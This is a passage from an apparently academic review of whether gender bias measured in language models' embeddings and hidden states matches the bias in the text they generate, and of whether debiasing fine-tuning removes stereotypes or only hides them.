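Katô and Miyao acknowledge that static embeddings are very different from chatbots. Bouchouchi and colleagues applied the idea of matching to instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They took both measurements from identical prompts, so the vectors and the text concern the same sentences as well as the same occupations.

Each prompt joins one of the six neutral openings, such as "My friend", to an item of one of six kinds:

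| Kind of item | Example of a prompt | Role in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Professions | Someone I know is a secretary | Gender stereotypes expected |
| Sports | My friend loves boxing | Gender stereotypes expected |
| Diseases | A person I met has diabetes | Control |
| Months | Someone I know was born in January | Control |
| Languages | This person speaks French | Control |
| Colours | My friend likes the color blue | Control |

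The controls test whether the method detects gender stereotypes rather than any difference in meaning. Diabetes and asthma differ in many ways, but there is much less reason to expect a model to associate one with women and the other with men. If the diseases had scored as strongly gendered as the professions, the scores would have been hard to trust.

Each item had 60 continuations of up to 50 tokens, and its score is the number labelled female minus the number labelled male, divided by 60. The labelling model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, was allowed to use explicit words such as "she" or "mother" but not professions or stereotypes. Without that rule, it could have labelled nurses as female by default and added the bias under study to the scores. The researchers also checked a sample of the labels by hand.

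Suppose "nurse" scores +0.9, "librarian" +0.5, "cook" −0.5 and "electrician" −0.9. The plain average of the four scores is zero because the female and male leanings cancel out, which would make the model look unbiased. The polarization score avoids this by measuring how far the scores lie from the middle. Here the distances are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, so the polarization score is 0.70.

For the vectors, the researchers used the final token's hidden states from the same prompts. Their gender direction is a weighted version of the average difference between paired female and male texts:

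$$v^{l}=\frac{\hat{\Sigma}_{l}^{-1}\,\bar{\Delta}^{l}}{\lVert\hat{\Sigma}_{l}^{-1}\,\bar{\Delta}^{l}\rVert}$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}^{l}$ is the average difference between the female and male hidden states at layer $l$, and $\hat{\Sigma}_{l}$ measures how much that difference varies between pairs. Multiplying by the inverse of $\hat{\Sigma}_{l}$ gives less weight to dimensions where the difference varies more, and dividing by the length gives the direction unit length. An item's latent score is its average projection onto this direction. The latent polarization score for each kind of item is the scaled spread of its items' latent scores. The researchers compared this polarization score with the middle 95% of the results from random directions.

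The last step is to compare the two sets of item scores. Bouchouchi and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, computed separately for each layer and each kind of item. When there are no ties, the formula is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. Continuing the example, let the latent scores be 2.5 for "nurse", 0.8 for "cook", 0.5 for "librarian" and −1.5 for "electrician". The order matches the order in the text except that "cook" and "librarian" have swapped places. Two of the differences are therefore 1 and the others are 0, so $\rho$ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. If every output score shrank to a tenth of its size, the polarization score would fall to 0.07, but $\rho$ would still be 0.8, because the order would not change. A high rank correlation is thus compatible with either very biased or nearly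 neutral text.

Before debiasing fine-tuning, the text that the models generated was strongly polarized for professions. In Llama, "nurse", "secretary", "electrician" and "butcher" all scored more than 0.70 from zero, with "electrician" at −0.90. Llama's polarization score for all professions together was 0.44. Professions were the most polarized kind of item in all three models, followed by sports, and the four controls scored much lower.

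The hidden states had the same pattern. At layer 20 of Llama, "nurse" and "librarian" were far towards the female side, and "electrician" and "programmer" on the male side. The latent polarization of professions and sports was well above what the random directions produced, while that of the controls was close to it.

Bouchouchi and colleagues describe the correlation between the latent scores and the generated text as high for professions and sports, even in the earliest layers. For the controls, they describe it as close to zero at every layer. They plot the values by layer but don't state the coefficients in the body of the paper. The correlation for professions was also high when the models wrote bedtime stories and reading exercises for learners of English. These two tasks begin to extend the comparison to applications that generate text, since Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested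 only classifiers.

These prompts end with the name of the occupation, so in the first layers the final token's hidden state is still close to the stored vector for that word, or for its last piece. Because the correlation is already high in these layers, much of the ordering must come from something like a static embedding, before the model has made much use of the rest of the sentence.

The low correlation for the controls is not very informative, because two measures can correlate only if the items differ, and the diseases barely differed on either measure. If half the continuations about each disease mention a gender and these are evenly split, chance alone will typically move a disease's score by about 0.09 in either direction, so a ranking of ten diseases by these scores would mostly reflect noise. The controls do show that the method does not create large gender differences where none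 should exist.

The 14 professions have a different weakness, which is their small number. Sampling 60 continuations makes each score more precise but does not add professions. If the correlation across the 14 were 0.80, a standard approximation would put the 95% confidence interval at about 0.44 to 0.94, which ranges from a moderate link to an almost perfect one.

A high correlation may also reflect only coarse agreement. If seven of the occupations were stereotypically female and seven male, and the vectors separated the two groups perfectly but ordered the occupations within each group at random, the rank correlation would still average 0.75. Several of the occupations in the study, such as nurse, secretary, electrician and butcher, have strong stereotypes, so they are easy to separate. A developer would learn more from knowing whether the vectors can identify which less obvious occupations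 are biased.

An and colleagues provide a harder test, since many of their 28 occupations had a fairly even mix of women and men. They too took both measurements from the same prompts, and their correlation for the same Llama model was only 0.61. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the output in this one was a choice between occupations rather than free text. Still, the result suggests that a high correlation across 14 occupations might not hold across a broader selection.

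Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem also found only moderate agreement, even though they tested the same seven categories of stereotypes about women at both levels. The correlation between bias in the embeddings and in the output was 0.55 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. For BERT it was 0.39, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), and the base version of Llama 2 gave inconsistent results.

Bouchouchi and colleagues contrast their finding with earlier reports of weak correlations. The contrast comes partly from study design, so both findings can be right. The earlier studies tested whether a more biased embedding or model produces a more biased application, whereas Bouchouchi and colleagues tested whether the occupations that are more gendered inside one model are also more gendered in the text it generates.

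### Measuring the two levels on different texts

If the link between a model's vectors and its output is stable, it should hold when the text changes. The best test of this starts from *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022). They trained RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, to resolve coreference and to identify people's occupations from biographies. They trained some versions on the original data and others on data altered to reduce bias.

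Their embedding-level measure uses a probe, a separate classifier trained to recover gender from the model's hidden states, rather than a gender direction. A probe's accuracy can mislead because the probe may memorise its training examples. They therefore trained it on larger and larger portions of the data and measured how far its predictions could compress the remaining gender labels. The easier it is to read gender from the hidden states, the higher the compression.

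For coreference, compression tracked the gap on WinoBias closely:

| Change to the training data | Compression | F1 gap on WinoBias, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Added copies with the genders swapped | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| Added swapped copies and removed names | 1.54 | 2.42 |
| None | 1.98 | 6.63 |
| Removed names | 2.07 | 7.26 |

The four versions rank in the same order in both columns. A version of WEAT for hidden states also detected the effect of debiasing here, but it did not distinguish between the versions trained to identify occupations.

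For occupations, the correlations were lower at first. Training on equal numbers of women and men in each occupation greatly reduced the bias in the predictions but hardly changed compression. On one measure, which relates the model's accuracy gap in each occupation to the share of women in it, bias fell from 0.76 to 0.32. When Orgad and colleagues then retrained only the final classification layer, which turns the hidden states into predictions, it rose back to 0.70. The correlations with compression also increased after this retraining, so agreement between the two levels depended partly on the classification layer.

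Orgad and Belinkov then repeated the correlation test for occupations in *Choose Your Lenses*, still measuring output-level bias on the biographies but measuring compression on WinoBias sentences. When both were measured on the biographies, compression had accounted for 57% of the variation in one measure of output-level bias (r² = 0.567). With WinoBias sentences, it accounted for 2.5% (r² = 0.025).

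None of the paper's nine measures of output-level bias had an r² above 0.03 once the datasets differed. The original correlations ranged from 0.046 to 0.567. Using the same texts at both levels was therefore necessary for a correlation in this experiment, but it did not guarantee one.

*Choose Your Lenses* concludes that researchers should measure embedding-level bias on data close to the task. A supporter of the matching view can go further and argue that the two datasets tested different things. In the original experiments, the probe for biographies had to recover the gender of the person described, while the one for WinoBias had to recover the stereotypical gender of an occupation with the pronouns hidden. A classifier can use the gender of a biography's subject in a biased way, even though recognising that gender is not itself a stereotype, and the occupation classifier read the same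 vector that the biographies probe examined. If the WinoBias measurements in the later paper used the same method, it is not surprising that they failed to predict the classifier's bias.

A sceptic can argue from the same result that matching the two measures itself produces the link between them. Developers mainly want an embedding test to warn them about bias in situations they have not tried. If the embedding score predicts bias only on the texts also used to measure the output, they can measure the output directly and have little need for the score.

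*Bias after Prompting* finds strong correlations between its two measures of bias when both come from the same coreference test. However, its "intrinsic" measure is based on the model's predictions, so the correlations compare one kind of output with another and do not test whether bias in the embeddings predicts bias in the generated text.

The prompts of Bouchouchi and colleagues raise a subtler version of this problem. A decoder predicts the next token from the final token's hidden state, so a gender direction estimated from female and male texts may largely separate vectors that make "she" likely from vectors that make "he" likely. Near the last layer, the latent score may correlate with the text because it almost forecasts the next few words. This cannot explain the high correlation in the earliest layers, which is better evidence for a real link. Researchers could test how much the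 correlation depends on sharing a prompt by taking the latent scores from one set of openings and the text from another. Bouchouchi and colleagues also deleted the gender direction to see whether the text changed, which is a more direct test of whether the model uses it.

In another experiment, An and colleagues gave four models a prompt that stated a person's name and occupation and then asked whether the person was male or female. They compared the name's vector at its first appearance, before the occupation, with its vector at its next appearance, after the occupation. Only the later vector could reflect the occupation, so the difference between the two shows what the occupation added. This method does not rely on a correlation across a handful of items.

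After a stereotypically female occupation, the name's vector moved towards the female side of the gender direction, and the model gave a higher probability to the answer "female". Stereotypically male occupations had the opposite effect on both. The pattern held in all four models, and in three of them the vectors of names that strongly suggest one gender moved less than those of ambiguous names. Because the researchers changed only the occupation in the prompt, quirks of wording are unlikely to explain why the vector and the answer shifted together. But asking directly for a person's gender is an unusual way to elicit a stereotype, and a model might behave differently when it writes freely.

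Some newer evidence suggests that the two levels can agree even without shared texts. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied several social groups, not only gender. They measured whether fine-tuning moved the vectors for sentences about a group closer to those for negative statements such as "This person is unreliable". They compared this shift with the change in the model's output on separate benchmarks for stereotypes and toxic language. The vectors and the output came from different texts, which had only the same or similar social groups in common.

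The two changes were correlated in 15 of 18 combinations of model family, benchmark and fine-tuning method, and the strongest correlation had an absolute value of 0.84. The correlation was weakest for Gemma and was close to zero (−0.04) in one of its settings. When Jeliński and colleagues accounted for several groups' scores coming from the same fine-tuned model, the correlation remained clear in 14 of the 18 combinations.

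These results are evidence that shared wording is not the only possible source of a correlation. But the researchers created the range of bias by training one copy of each model on harmful responses and another on harmless ones, then blending the two in different proportions. Harmful training could make the vectors and the text worse for every group at once, so the correlation may partly reflect a version's general harmfulness rather than its bias against a particular group.

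## The view that tuning hides bias without removing it

Even if a model's vectors and text show the same gender bias before tuning, they can differ afterwards, and on this view they usually do. For example, a tuned model's vectors still associate nurses with women, but tuning has trained it not to write "she" when referring to a nurse.

### Deleting the gender direction from static embeddings

This view predates chatbots. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two ways of debiasing static embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues had taken an existing word2vec embedding and removed the component along the gender direction from every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". Zhao and colleagues had trained a new embedding with the GloVe algorithm, pushing gender information into the last entry of each vector so that users could drop that entry. Both methods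 greatly reduced the words' projections onto the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg asked how the methods affected the distances between the supposedly neutral words.

For the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, a little algebra shows why these distances barely change. If $g$ is the gender direction, scaled to length one, deleting it turns a word's vector $w$ into $w'=w-(w\cdot g)\,g$. For two words $u$ and $w$, the new dot product is

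$$u'\cdot w'=u\cdot w-(u\cdot g)(w\cdot g)$$

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have vectors of length one, a dot product of 0.60, and projections of 0.30 and 0.25 onto the gender direction. Deleting that direction subtracts only 0.075 from the dot product, and rescaling both vectors to length one brings it back up to 0.57. Neither vector now has a component towards "she", but the two are almost as close as before.

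Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in each original embedding, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They then clustered the debiased vectors of these words into two groups by distance alone. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict which way a word had originally leaned, and tested it on 4,000 others. They counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated that count with the word's original lean.

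| Test | word2vec, original | word2vec, debiased | GloVe, standard | GloVe, gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

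Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows, so most of the information survived. In both debiased embeddings, female names were still closer than male names to family words, and male names were closer to career words. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. They worried more about a program that screens job applications than about "nurse" lying near "she". The program could learn to favour men through words that men tend to use, even if it never saw the applicant's gender.

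Some of what survived debiasing may reflect topic, though. The most female words in the word2vec embedding included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male included "rookie" and "training camp". A program that could tell words about clothes and babies from words about sport would sort many of these correctly without any further information about gender. The professions are a fairer test because they are all jobs, but even jobs form topics, such as care work and building trades. Gonen and Goldberg showed that a low projection is poor evidence that an embedding is free of gender stereotypes, but they tested only the vectors, not how lowering the projection affects a finished system. Debiased embeddings did narrow the WinoBias gap in the coreference system that Zhao and colleagues tested.

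### Debiasing fine-tuning in Llama, Mistral and Gemma

Deleting a direction edits the vectors directly, while fine-tuning a chatbot is meant to change its text and changes the vectors only incidentally. There is therefore even more reason to suspect that stereotypes survive in the vectors after fine-tuning. Bouchouchi and colleagues tested this by measuring the vectors and the text from the same prompts before and after debiasing fine-tuning. Their three models were already instruction-tuned, but Llama still had a polarization score of 0.44 for professions, so instruction tuning had not hidden the stereotypes in this test.

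The training changed the models' scores on a broad knowledge test and an instruction-following test by about three points at most, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain any fall in bias.

The generated text became much more neutral after fine-tuning. Llama's score for "electrician" moved from −0.90 to −0.17. One of its earlier continuations about a secretary described a married woman with a child, while a later one called the secretary "they" and described a new project at work. Scores for professions and sports ended up close to those for the controls, such as diseases and months, although the effect was weaker in Mistral.

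The hidden states changed less clearly. Latent polarization, the spread of the items along the gender direction, fell for professions and sports but stayed above the range that random directions produced. For professions, the tuned model's hidden states had about as high a rank correlation with the text generated before fine-tuning as the original hidden states did. Bouchouchi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly controls whether the model expresses its bias and does little to change what it has encoded.

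The rank correlation is weaker evidence for this view than it seems, because it doesn't depend on the size of the scores. Suppose fine-tuning reduces the output scores in the earlier example to +0.2 for "nurse", +0.1 for "librarian", −0.1 for "cook" and −0.2 for "electrician". The polarization score falls from 0.70 to 0.15, but the rank correlation with the latent scores is still 0.8.

The rank correlation can also stay the same when the latent scores shrink. The latent scores in the example were 2.5, 0.5, 0.8 and −1.5. If fine-tuning cut them to 0.25, 0.05, 0.08 and −0.15, it would remove nine tenths of the spread in the vectors, yet their rank correlation with the text from before fine-tuning would still be 0.8. A surviving correlation shows that the model still orders occupations by gender in the old way, but not that the bias is as large as before. Bouchouchi and colleagues acknowledge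 that the measure captures stable ranks and not a reduction in scale.

Latent polarization measures the size of the gender spread in the vectors, so the case that fine-tuning hides bias depends mostly on how far that measure fell. The output score for "electrician" shrank by about 80%. If the spread in the vectors shrank by only a tenth, the remaining bias can fairly be called hidden. If it also shrank by 80%, fine-tuning removed most of the bias at both levels. Bouchouchi and colleagues plot the values without stating a percentage, and their descriptions suggest somewhat different answers. They call the decrease at layer 20 slight, but they also write that the scores across the layers approach the random range. Because the scores stay above that range, gender information is still detectable, but this doesn't show that it is largely intact.

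The results for reading exercises for learners of English look more like hiding. Fine-tuning lowered the polarization of Llama's text from 0.28 to 0.08, while latent polarization stayed well above the random range. The tuned hidden states still ordered occupations much as the old text did, but their correlation with the tuned model's own text fell substantially. Noise could explain part of that fall. If half of the 60 texts about each profession mention a gender, and each of these is equally likely to be male or female, chance alone gives a polarization score of about 0.07. The tuned model's score of 0.08 may therefore reflect hardly any real differences between professions for the hidden states to correlate with.

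Bouchouchi and colleagues then gave the tuned models an extra instruction to write in line with old-fashioned gender roles, and the stereotypes came back. Llama's polarization score for professions rose to 0.39, close to the 0.44 from before fine-tuning. This is good evidence that fine-tuning had not erased the stereotypes from the weights, since the instruction did not list which jobs belong to which gender. The similarity of the two scores is weaker evidence, because the 0.44 comes from prompts without the instruction. They do not report the untuned model's score with the instruction. If it were 0.80, for example, fine-tuning would have roughly halved the response.

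### Images that look female inside the model and male in its answers

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) found a more direct mismatch between hidden states and answers, in models that read images. The researchers tested four open-weight models on pictures of people at work whose faces and bodies gave no clue to their gender. They made about 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations with an image generator, and a person checked every picture.

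A vision-language model cuts an image into patches and gives each patch a vector, which passes through the same layers as the vectors of words. The researchers converted each patch's hidden state into a form they could compare with word embeddings. They then found its 20 nearest neighbours in a balanced list of male and female words and averaged their labels:

$$\mathrm{LALS}(t,l)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i$$

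Here $t$ is the patch, $l$ is the layer, $k$ is 20, and $g_i$ is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. A patch with 14 female and 6 male neighbours scores 0.4. An image's score is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest lean in either direction. When the researchers shuffled the gender labels in the word list, 98% of the signal disappeared, so the score depends on gender and not on some general property of the vectors.

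Three of the models almost never mentioned a gender when asked to describe what the person was doing. The researchers then asked the models to guess whether the person was male or female. The table gives the percentage of "male" answers.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Florist | 66% | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
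| Nurse | 87% | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the hidden states leaned female in the middle layers, but this lean collapsed towards the last layer. For firefighters and construction workers, the male lean lasted through the whole network. The female lean also affected the model's answers. When the researchers deleted a gender direction from the image vectors at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, the share of nurses the model called female fell from 65% to 30%.

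To find out whether tuning causes the collapse, Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B with its base version. The base model had the same pattern in a milder form. They infer that the first stage of training creates the suppression and that instruction tuning strengthens it. This weakens the study as proof that tuning hides bias, because most of the mismatch was there before tuning. The comparison also covers only one model.

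Calling nine hairdressers in ten male is itself a bias towards treating a man as the default person, so the male answers don't hide a female stereotype behind neutrality. The contrast between the neutral descriptions and the lopsided guesses is a clearer case of concealment.

These results do not transfer easily to text-only models. When the researchers gave Qwen2-VL occupation names without an image, the female lean of "nurse", "florist" and "librarian" grew towards the last layers, the opposite of what happened with images.

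### Stereotypes that return in indirect tests

Other researchers argue that bias remains hidden, using only the text that models generate. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, began with tests that GPT-4 passed. When given ambiguous questions that invite a stereotype, it correctly answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information. They then adapted the Implicit Association Test into a prompt. The model gets a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and writes "Julia" or "Ben" after each.

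The bias score is the share of family words the model assigned to Julia plus the share of career words it assigned to Ben, minus 1. If Julia gets three of seven family words and Ben gets six of seven career words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. The score is 1 when every word follows the stereotype and 0 when the words are split evenly. The eight tuned models, including four open Llama-based models, showed moderate bias on average in associating gender with science, careers and power. The larger Llama 2 chat models tended to be more biased than the smallest. Bai and colleagues hypothesize that tuning may have erased associations in smaller models that larger ones retained, but they did not examine the mechanism.

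They also had the models write short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and decide who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. Its answers depended heavily on the form of the question. When asked about one person at a time, GPT-4 said yes to women studying science 91% of the time, but when it had to divide science and the humanities between a woman and a man, it was more likely to assign science to the man.

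Bai and colleagues could not read GPT-4's vectors, so they compared its word associations with WEAT scores from two embedding models that OpenAI sells separately. The two measures had a correlation of 0.36 across individual prompts, and 0.72 after averaging the prompts for each stereotype. In an open Llama 3 chat model, whose vectors they could read directly, the two measures agreed for whole stereotypes but not for individual prompts.

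None of this compares a model before and after tuning, so it cannot show that tuning hid anything. It does show that a model can pass a direct test of bias and fail an indirect one. In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a blog post about an early version of the paper, Jessica Hullman (2024) found this unsurprising. She argued that fine-tuning changes a model's responses only to inputs like those it was tuned on, and that the new preferences largely disappear on other inputs. On her account, the tuning left the stereotype unchanged, so nothing needs to be actively suppressing it.

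A later experiment comes closer to separating what a model has learned from what it writes. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word association test with and without reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. They averaged the results over 15 stereotypes, three of them about gender.

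| Model family | Bias score without reasoning | Bias score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The two GPT scores come from different models, but for Claude the researchers switched reasoning on and off in a single model, Claude Opus 4.1. The weights stayed the same, so the drop from 0.59 to 0.18 cannot have come from removing associations from them. This shows that a model's text can become far less stereotyped while the stereotypes stay in its weights. Debiasing fine-tuning may not work the same way, because it changes the weights or adds to them.

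Apsel and Jones also tested words with no social meaning, such as "cause", which people rate as neutral although it often appears next to words for bad things. Reasoning did not reduce the models' associations for these words. The researchers suggest that reasoning may bring in values from the models' training, which discourage social stereotypes but do not apply to a word like "cause".

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim in *Redirected, Not Removed*, arguing that safety training teaches models to resist stereotypes when a question is obviously a test of bias, while the same stereotypes come out in less obvious tasks. The researchers work at Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI safety tools. They gave seven models about 45,000 prompts in seven kinds of task and measured the share of answered prompts in which the model chose the stereotyped option. The average for gender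 was 0.654, where 0.5 is neutral.

Kumar and colleagues' own averages fit the argument badly. In the most explicit task, choosing which of two people should get authority or resources, the models refused 16.1% of the prompts and gave stereotyped answers to 98.0% of the rest. In sentence completion, a less obvious test, they refused 9.7% and gave stereotyped answers to 81.5% of the rest. Even if every refusal counts as unbiased, roughly 82% of responses in the explicit task and 74% in sentence completion were stereotyped. Claude Haiku 4.5 does fit the argument, since it picked the stereotyped option in only 15.6% of its answers when asked which of two scenarios was more plausible.

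The study is useful evidence that a single benchmark cannot measure a model's overall bias. But it did not measure vectors or compare any model with its untuned version, so it does not show the process its title describes.

### Knowing a stereotype and applying it

The objection that a novelist can write about a society's gender roles without sharing them also applies to the re-elicitation experiment of Bouchouchi and colleagues. Gender bias means attaching a gender to someone when the text gives no reason to, and an instruction to follow old-fashioned gender roles gives the model a reason. A model that responds with a female secretary is following that instruction, and a model that could not do so would be worse at history and fiction. Some of the tuned Llama's responses even described a stereotype without applying it. One called boxing "a sport traditionally associated with masculinity"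 and gave no gender to the friend who loved boxing.

Vectors are ambiguous in the same way. A model must associate "nurse" with women somehow to represent the fact that most nurses are women, and a gender direction will pick up that association whether or not the model ever uses it to guess a particular nurse's gender. Hullman points out that people want to keep many such associations, including the fact that men have historically worked outside the home more often than women. Bai and colleagues add that a model with no associations might be unable to recognise stereotypes.

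Research on race suggests that this last worry is realistic. According to *Aligned but Blind* (2025), base models were equally likely to interpret "black" and "white" as races or as colours in ambiguous prompts, while aligned models were 52.2% less likely to interpret them as races. Yet the aligned models produced more biased associations. The paper argues that a model must represent race before it can suppress a stereotype, and therefore tries to reduce bias by strengthening the representation of race in the models' hidden states. These findings are a counterexample to the idea that tuning leaves a model's internal representations unchanged, and a warning against assuming that a model with less information about a group is less biased. Gender may differ, because words such as "she" and "woman" have no second meaning unrelated to gender.

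The objection does not cover all the evidence. Before debiasing fine-tuning, Llama wrote almost exclusively about male electricians, even though nobody had requested a stereotype. The word association test is less clear evidence, since a model told to sort "wedding" and "office" between Julia and Ben might reasonably infer that the user wants the conventional answer. The workshop decision is better evidence of bias because it affects what someone gets to do. But an association need not carry over into decisions. In the experiment with Chilean surnames, most models linked elite names to elite schools on request, but the link barely affected how they scored applicants.

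Several experiments could separate knowledge from bias. The simplest is to instruct the tuned model to reverse the roles, with women as electricians and men as nurses. If it follows this instruction as readily as the old-fashioned one, its response to the old-fashioned one mostly reflects instruction-following. If it still makes the nurses female, the stereotype is strong enough to override the request. Researchers should also give both instructions to the untuned model to learn how much of the response is due to fine-tuning.

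Neutral requests of a kind that the fine-tuning did not cover are an even better test, because any stereotype in the response comes from the model. For example, fine-tuning did not reduce the bias in the bedtime stories that Bouchouchi and colleagues requested.

It is useful to distinguish a model's internal gender information about an occupation from its gender information about a person. A model with knowledge but no bias would associate nursing with women in a sentence about the history of the profession, but its representation of the friend in "My friend is a nurse" would not become more female. An and colleagues measured almost exactly this by comparing a name's vector before and after the model had processed the person's occupation. Repeating their experiment before and after debiasing fine-tuning would show whether the training had removed the link between the occupation and the person's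 represented gender or had only made the model less likely to write "she".

Further training can also reveal bias that survived debiasing. When Orgad and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a debiased occupation classifier, most of its bias returned on one measure, without any request for stereotypes. The hidden states clearly still held usable gender information, although the retrained layer may have learned some of the bias from its training examples. For a chatbot, researchers could avoid that problem by continuing to train the debiased model on text that never mentions people. If it then went back to writing about male electricians in response to neutral prompts, the stereotype must have survived in the weights, because neither the new text nor the prompts could have supplied it.

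## The view that tuning changes the embeddings too

Tuning that makes a chatbot's text less stereotyped must change something inside the model, because the model computes every word from its hidden states. Researchers disagree about what changes. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues argue that debiasing works partly by correcting the distances between vectors, so that a job word is about equally close to male and female words.

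Their evidence comes from comparing BERT-large with a version trained on gender-swapped text, and Llama-2-7B with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta tuned with human feedback to be helpful and safe. In each model, they took the last-layer hidden states of a gender word and a job word from the same text and computed the cosine between them.

### Comparing two sets of cosines

Over many texts, this gives one set of cosines for male words and another for female words. The researchers compared the sets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic $D$, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

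$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{female}}(x)-F_{\text{male}}(x)\right|$$

Here $F_{\text{female}}(x)$ is the share of the female words' cosines that are no higher than $x$, and $F_{\text{male}}(x)$ is the same for the male words. Suppose the cosines with "nurse" are 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 for five female words, and 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.65 for five male words. At $x=0.45$, the share is two fifths for the female words and four fifths for the male words. No other value of $x$ gives a larger gap, so $D$ is 0.4. $D$ would be 0 if the two distributions were identical and 1 if they did not overlap.

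$D$ depends only on the order of the cosines, so it would stay the same if tuning raised every cosine in a model without changing their order. This makes $D$ safer than a difference in averages for comparing two models. But $D$ has no sign, so it does not show which gender lies closer to the job.

### BERT and gender-swapped text

Before measuring anything, the researchers trained both versions of BERT to predict which candidates a company would shortlist for a job. The 60,000 training examples included each candidate's education, skills, country and gender. The researchers measured how close "male" and "female" lay to the job word in records for two occupations, human resources (HR) and plumber. They also wrote 40 pairs of sentences about a wider range of jobs, changing only the gender word within each pair.

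| Texts | $D$, original BERT | $D$, BERT with gender-swapped text |
|---|---|---|
| HR records | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Plumber records | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Written sentences | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The gaps in the real records narrowed substantially. For the written sentences, neither model had a significant gap. The remaining gap for plumbers was not significant either (p = 0.55), although the smaller gap for HR was (p = 0.0003). The difference comes from sample size, since the p-values correspond to about 50 plumber records per gender and roughly 500 HR records. With 50 records per gender, chance alone produces an average $D$ of about 0.17, so the plumber result is compatible with either no remaining gap or a moderate one.

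The direction of the plumber gap is a bigger problem for the argument. In the original BERT, "female" was closer to "plumber" than "male" was, the opposite of the stereotype. Between the two versions, the cosines for "male" changed a great deal while those for "female" changed little, so the gap seems to have closed mainly because "male" moved closer to "plumber". This made the vectors more even without weakening a stereotype.

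### Llama 2 and its chat version

For Llama 2, the researchers built WinoDec, a set of 4,000 short texts that combine 100 jobs with 40 gender words. Half the jobs are stereotypically male and half stereotypically female, according to US labour statistics. Each text makes the same statement twice, in opposite orders, as in "The nurse is a woman. The woman is a nurse."

Because a decoder's vectors draw only on earlier words, the researchers used the second job word, which follows both gender words, and compared it with each of them:

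| Position of the gender word | Jobs | $D$, base model | $D$, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sentence | Stereotypically female | 0.258 | 0.151 |
| Second sentence | Stereotypically male | 0.223 | 0.167 |
| First sentence | Stereotypically female | 0.049 | 0.084 |
| First sentence | Stereotypically male | 0.092 | 0.078 |

When both words were in the second sentence, the gap fell by about 41% for female jobs and 25% for male jobs. When the gender word was in the first sentence, the gap for female jobs rose and became statistically significant. All four gaps in the chat model were significant, so chat training at best reduced the gaps without eliminating them.

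Each $D$ here compares 1,000 cosines for male words with 1,000 for female words. If these were independent, the sampling error in the change from one model to the other would be about 0.03. Only the fall from 0.258 to 0.151 is clearly larger than that. But the cosines reuse the same 20 words for each gender and the same 50 jobs, so they are not independent and the real uncertainty is larger. The rise for female jobs and the two smaller falls may well be noise.

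### Other explanations for the narrower gaps

In the base Llama, with both words in the second sentence, female words lay closer than male words to stereotypically female jobs, as expected, but also to stereotypically male jobs. A stereotype would appear as a difference between the two kinds of job, which is what WEAT measures. Values of $D$ cannot simply be subtracted, but 0.258 and 0.223 are similar enough to suggest that much of the gap arose because female words lay closer to job words in general. Chat training could have reduced that general tendency without changing the stereotype. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues could test this by computing a WEAT-style difference from the cosines they already have.

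Chat training also changes much besides bias. Between the base and chat models, the cosines for female jobs shifted by a $D$ of 0.334 for female words and 0.431 for male words, more than the original gap between the genders. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues take these shifts as confirmation that debiasing changed the representations. But Jeliński and colleagues warn that fine-tuning reshapes the whole space of hidden states, so raw cosines from two versions of a model cannot be compared directly.

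To address this, they describe each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed anchor sentences, which each version of the model processes separately. On one benchmark, they used this method and raw cosines to identify the Llama versions whose output had become more biased. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the anchor method scored 0.96 and raw cosines scored 0.78, so raw cosines do contain a signal, but a less reliable one.

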